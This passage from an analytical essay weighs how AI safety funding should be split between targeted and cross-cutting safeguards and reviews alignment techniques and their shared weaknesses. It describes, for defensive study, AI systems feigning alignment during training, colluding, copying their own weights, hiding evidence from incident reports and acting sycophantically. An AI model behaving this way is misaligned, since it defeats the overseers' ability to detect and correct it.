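Only the first of these changes was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it is in the opposite direction to a distraction effect. The drop of 0.42 came very close to significance, so it deserves some attention. But the third experiment was larger, and its result for impact is roughly compatible with anything from a drop of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4, so a distraction effect as large as the one in the second experiment is unlikely. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

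These experiments are good evidence about how individuals react to a few headlines, but much weaker evidence about institutions, because a person can worry about two risks at once more easily than a ministry can fund work on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute did not need a change in public opinion when it dropped bias from its remit.

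Institutional distraction is also difficult to prove. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps, one of which is that talk about extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which then draws attention from present harms. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT itself attracted the investment and made people worry about extinction. It accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms by opposing regulation while promising to regulate themselves.

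Money for catastrophic risks also doesn't always come at the expense of other AI safety work. A donor who cares only about extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention, and would never have funded research on biased hiring. Crowding out is most likely within an organisation with a fixed budget or number of staff.

### Should AI safety include every kind of harm?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition, which they call the Safety Conception, covers bias, privacy and misinformation as well as terrorism and loss of control. They contrast it with the Catastrophic Conception, under which the field is mainly about catastrophes caused by future systems. They also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of engineering, because that would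 exclude philosophical work on AI's goals and most proposals for regulation.

They ask which definition would be best to have, rather than how people use the term. They judge each definition by whether it explains what the field's research has in common and whether it would help reduce harm.

Much AI safety research has no special connection to catastrophe. For instance, researchers study how to make today's models resist hostile inputs, and the results apply to small harms as well as large ones. Language models can also produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both appear in the text they learned from. A definition of AI safety that separated the two would hide this shared cause.

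For the second test, they imagine one research community that ranks projects only by how much harm they would prevent, and another that considers only catastrophes. They expect the first to prevent more harm, because the second automatically passes over good projects and ignores experts on everyday harms. The narrow definition also rewards presentation, since if two papers reported similar experiments on a current model, only the one that mentioned future catastrophes would count as safety research. Companies could also use this definition to talk about safety while resisting rules on the harms their products cause now.

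The second argument is almost true by definition if the community can judge projects accurately, because picking the best projects from a full list can't do worse than picking from part of it. But people don't judge accurately, and their errors could favour either side. Reviewers may undervalue work on catastrophes because its benefits are so hard to demonstrate. If so, reserving money for that work could prevent more harm than open competition. Specialised conferences and teams also let people learn from others working on the same problem.

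The Safety Conception doesn't require equal spending on all harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that catastrophes should come first if work on them prevents more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it doesn't. In the earlier example with five failure modes, a funder who follows their rule would put about two-thirds of its budget into the largest harm and nothing into the smallest two, and this focused programme would still fit their definition.

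Their practical advice stops short of calling for comprehensive coverage. They want researchers on both kinds of harm to publish in the same places, companies to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams, and funders to consider projects that don't mention catastrophe. A funder could follow this advice and still give most of its money to preventing pandemics, as long as it first compared that work with the alternatives.

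## Can one safeguard cover many failure modes?

A *cross-cutting safeguard* reduces several failure modes at once, so a funder who can fund one has less need to choose between covering a few failure modes and covering many. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests can prevent some scams, some cyberattacks and some help with weapons. Such safeguards resemble horizontal health programmes, or the laboratories that several services share in a diagonal programme.

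The five failure modes in the earlier budget example cause 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4 units of harm. A safeguard that cuts every harm by 10% prevents 10 units, while one that cuts only the largest harm by 15% prevents 9, so the shared safeguard is better if both cost the same. The targeted safeguard would be better if the largest failure mode caused more than two-thirds of the total harm. If it caused 90 of the 100 units, the targeted safeguard would prevent 13.5 units and the shared one would still prevent 10.

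The shared safeguard also has to work on the largest harm. If it cut the four smaller harms by 10%, it would need to cut the largest by at least 8.3% to match the targeted safeguard. A measure that stops many scams but hardly any pandemics would fall short of that.

A shared safeguard can be worth funding even if it is much less efficient than targeted work against each harm. In the earlier example, the funder had 60 units of money, and the best split among targeted projects left 35.3 units of harm. The table shows the results if the funder can also buy a shared safeguard that needs two or four times as much money as targeted work to achieve the same percentage cut in each harm.

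| Shared safeguard | Spent on largest harm | Spent on other single harms | Spent on shared safeguard | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None available | 39.3 | 20.7 | 0 | 35.3 |
| Needs twice the money | 8.1 | 0 | 51.9 | 21.9 |
| Needs four times the money | 35.8 | 13.9 | 10.3 | 35.2 |
| Needs twice the money, no effect on largest harm | 34.6 | 0 | 25.4 | 31.8 |

The shared safeguard should get most of the budget if it costs twice as much, but it is barely worth having if it costs four times as much. Nobody has measured where real safeguards fall in this range, but we can identify which failure modes each one could affect.

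### Alignment training

*Alignment training* teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. In the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the raters reward harmless behaviour, the model should produce fewer insults, biased answers and instructions for weapons, and be less likely to pursue goals of its own. One round of training can affect all of these. Saeri and colleagues also note that measures applied to a model can reduce many risks.

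Alignment training works poorly when a request looks innocent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of an attacker who asks a model for a persuasive email. The request doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or for stealing passwords, and only the attacker knows which. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to people who make them for honest reasons.

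It also does little about harms that come from a model doing what its owner wants, such as mass unemployment or a government using AI to entrench itself. A mistake in the training can affect conversations on many subjects, as happened with OpenAI's sycophantic update.

### Security of model weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers it uses to turn inputs into outputs. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing requests. Protecting the weights therefore helps prevent every kind of misuse that the developer's other safeguards would block, from scams to biological weapons. This protection should also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself to other computers.

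The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, says there were no confirmed public cases of theft of model weights as of December 2025. But it also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Developers could make some improvements quickly, but securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

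Even perfect security would not stop people from misusing a model through an ordinary account, and it would do nothing about *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If an open-weight model will have the same dangerous ability in six months, protecting the closed one delays access to that ability by six months at most.

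Open-weight models need safeguards that still work after release. The most promising is removing dangerous material from the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences that developers add later, though it may also remove some useful knowledge from the model.

### Incident reporting and response

When a company reports a failure, other companies can fix the same problem before it hurts their own users. One reporting system can cover cyberattacks, chatbots that encourage self-harm and agents that delete customers' files. Developers can also respond directly, as Anthropic did in September 2025 when it detected and blocked an attempt to use its Claude models to automate cyberattacks. It later published an account of the attempt.

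The value of reporting depends on how often a failure would otherwise recur. Suppose a fault would cause 20 similar accidents at different companies, and a report leads everyone to fix it after the second. Reporting then prevents 90% of the harm. If the fault would cause a single catastrophe, reporting can't prevent it unless someone has a near miss first and reports that.

Reports also achieve little when companies know about a problem and don't fix it. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how to reduce them, but market incentives were too weak to make companies act. Grok's sexual images fit this description. A regulator that receives reports therefore needs the power to order repairs. Even that may not be enough for open-weight models, because their developers can't force people to install a corrected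 version.

### Society's general resilience

*Resilience* is society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. A hospital can disconnect infected computers during a cyberattack and restore its records from offline backups. Governments can stockpile vaccines and antibiotics.

Most of these measures address one kind of harm but work against several of its possible causes. Offline backups don't help in a pandemic, but they work whether the attacker is a person, a person using AI or an AI system acting alone. A stockpile of antibiotics helps against natural outbreaks as well as deliberate ones. The measures therefore have some benefit even if an AI attack never happens, which is an advantage when nobody knows how likely one is.

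The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists some measures that could apply to many kinds of harm, including public education, independent audits, insurance and keeping humans involved in important decisions, but it finds little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against AI risks. The most general measures seem especially hard to evaluate, because it is difficult to identify the specific harms that a measure like public education prevented.

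Resilience in one place can also depend on resilience elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept staff from getting to work. Funding is another limit, because the benefits of resilience are spread across society and no single company has much reason to pay for it. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting societal systems totalled up to £4 million, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024.

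### When safeguards fail together

No safeguard works every time, so developers often combine several, an approach called *defence in depth*. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time, and harm occurs only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, all three fail only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause, such as a trick that fools all three. That cause makes all three fail together 5% of the time. Their other failures rarely coincide, so the chance that all three fail is about 5%, or 50 times what it would be if their failures were independent. If only 1% of each safeguard's failures had a common cause, the chance would still be about 0.2%, twice the independent figure.

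Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave the 5% almost unchanged. A much worse safeguard that failed half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would cut it to 2.5%.

Nuclear engineers have worked on common-cause failure for decades. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling it to 1975. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that when a plant's safety performance falls short, a greater potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the risk.

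A mistaken assumption can be a common cause of failure too. In 2008 an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. According to Sakharov's *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), the flow was far larger than the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis. Any protections that relied on that analysis would have shared its error, however many there were.

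AI safeguards may be especially prone to failing together, because developers increasingly use AI models to check other AI models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers separately wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent. Other researchers repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents using 23 models, and again found substantial overlap in the failures. Across many pairs of models, errors also become more alike as the models become more capable. A second model may therefore miss the same problems as the first, particularly if the two are closely related.

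### Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether alignment techniques share weaknesses. They consider seven conditions that might defeat a technique:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay its cost, including any loss of performance.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
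- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models carry the lessons of alignment training into new situations in dangerous ways.

They then judge which conditions would defeat each of seven techniques. The counts below come from the paper's summary of those judgements.

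| Technique | How it works | Conditions that defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates them, using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue and a person picks the winner | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
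| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |

The three techniques that are easiest to adopt (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training) share five weaknesses, so using all three would add much less protection than it seems to. Dangerous generalisation from training causes every technique except Scientist AI to fail, so it is the clearest candidate for a common cause of failure.

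Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from existing techniques to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions. Suppose the current technique fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the current one also fails, leaves a 5% risk that both fail. Adding one that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons leaves a 3% risk. They suggest combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly defeats both.

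The paper acknowledges that its table is a list of informed guesses. The number of weaknesses it lists doesn't rank the techniques, because one very likely weakness could be worse than five unlikely ones. The paper also contradicts itself on iterated amplification, which is not prone to deception or collusion according to the summary but may be prone to both according to the discussion. Nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model, let alone in combination with representation engineering. The argument for studying shared weaknesses is more convincing than any particular entry in the table.

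### Resilience instead of limits on models

Narayanan and Kapoor think society should rely mainly on resilience and much less on controlling who can build or use powerful models. They would put most defences against misuse where attacks arrive. Email filters and secure browsers, for example, can stop a phishing message whether a person or an AI wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect stronger infrastructure to help against misaligned AI too.

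*AI as Normal Technology* opposes most *nonproliferation* policies, such as licences for powerful models or bans on open weights. The knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread, and costs keep falling. Nonproliferation would also leave many products dependent on a few models, so one flaw could expose them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If a model then leaked, a society that had neglected its other defences would be poorly protected.

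Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts their view that AI will change jobs slowly but thinks its unpredictable dangers justify unusual government powers. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that withholding dangerous abilities can gain at most a few months. They point out that software tools have been better than people at finding security flaws for years, and that these tools helped defenders, who could search their own systems more deeply than attackers could. They accept that the change was painful at times and that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk now.

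Delaying a new attack tool by a few months could still be very useful. If hospitals need three months to repair a flaw, a four-month delay lets them finish in time. So resilience and limits on models work better together than the debate sometimes implies. The essay partly supports this, saying that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

The case for resilience is strongest in cybersecurity. Bengio and colleagues report that new models have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%, which helps defenders only if somebody fixes them. In biology, one study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can intervene at those points.

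They also concede that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. That is a weak safeguard for open weights in particular, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

### The Singapore Consensus

A broad research agenda can include shared safeguards without listing every harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) drew on an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It groups technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after deployment. This grouping suits work on shared safeguards, since a better way to test or monitor models could help with many failure modes.

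The 2026 edition made resilience a fourth area, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also identifies work that matters for every risk it covers:

- agreed risk thresholds
- secure facilities for outside testers
- safety practices within organisations
- shared incident reporting
- hardware that lets companies prove they are keeping their commitments

But the same edition sorts its most urgent priorities under seven headings, such as biological and chemical security, child safety and loss of control. Much of the work under them addresses only one danger, such as DNA screening to help prevent pandemics or filters for child abuse images. None of the seven headings is about bias or the concentration of power, so even this broad agenda has gaps.

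Bengio and colleagues found a high level of agreement on what research is worthwhile, but say not all contributors agree on how to prioritise it. A funder could use their agenda to find promising projects, but would still have to decide how much funding each one deserves.

### Are general safeguards too weak for the worst dangers?

The main objection to relying on shared safeguards is that they may be least effective against the most serious failure modes. A society that copes well with scams and ordinary cyberattacks could still be helpless against an engineered pandemic that spreads faster than hospitals can respond.

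Loss of control is a harder case, because a capable misaligned system might work against the safeguards. It could pretend to be aligned during training, try to copy its weights, and hide evidence that would otherwise appear in an incident report. Its abilities would then be a shared cause of failure in safeguards that look unrelated. Bengio and colleagues say that behaviour that undermines human control is already a major challenge for safety testing.

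This objection greatly changes how the budget should be divided. In the example with 60 units of money, a shared safeguard that needs twice as much money as targeted work should get about 52 units if it works on every harm. If it has no effect on the largest harm, it should get only 25, and about 35 should go to targeted work on that harm. The shared safeguard is still worth funding, but it can no longer replace a focused programme.

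Developers can test some safeguards in advance, for example by hiring experts to try to get weapons advice from a model and measuring how long its safeguards hold. Nobody can run a realistic trial of society's response to an AI takeover, so a funder who considers takeover the largest harm has good reason to pay for work aimed directly at preventing it.
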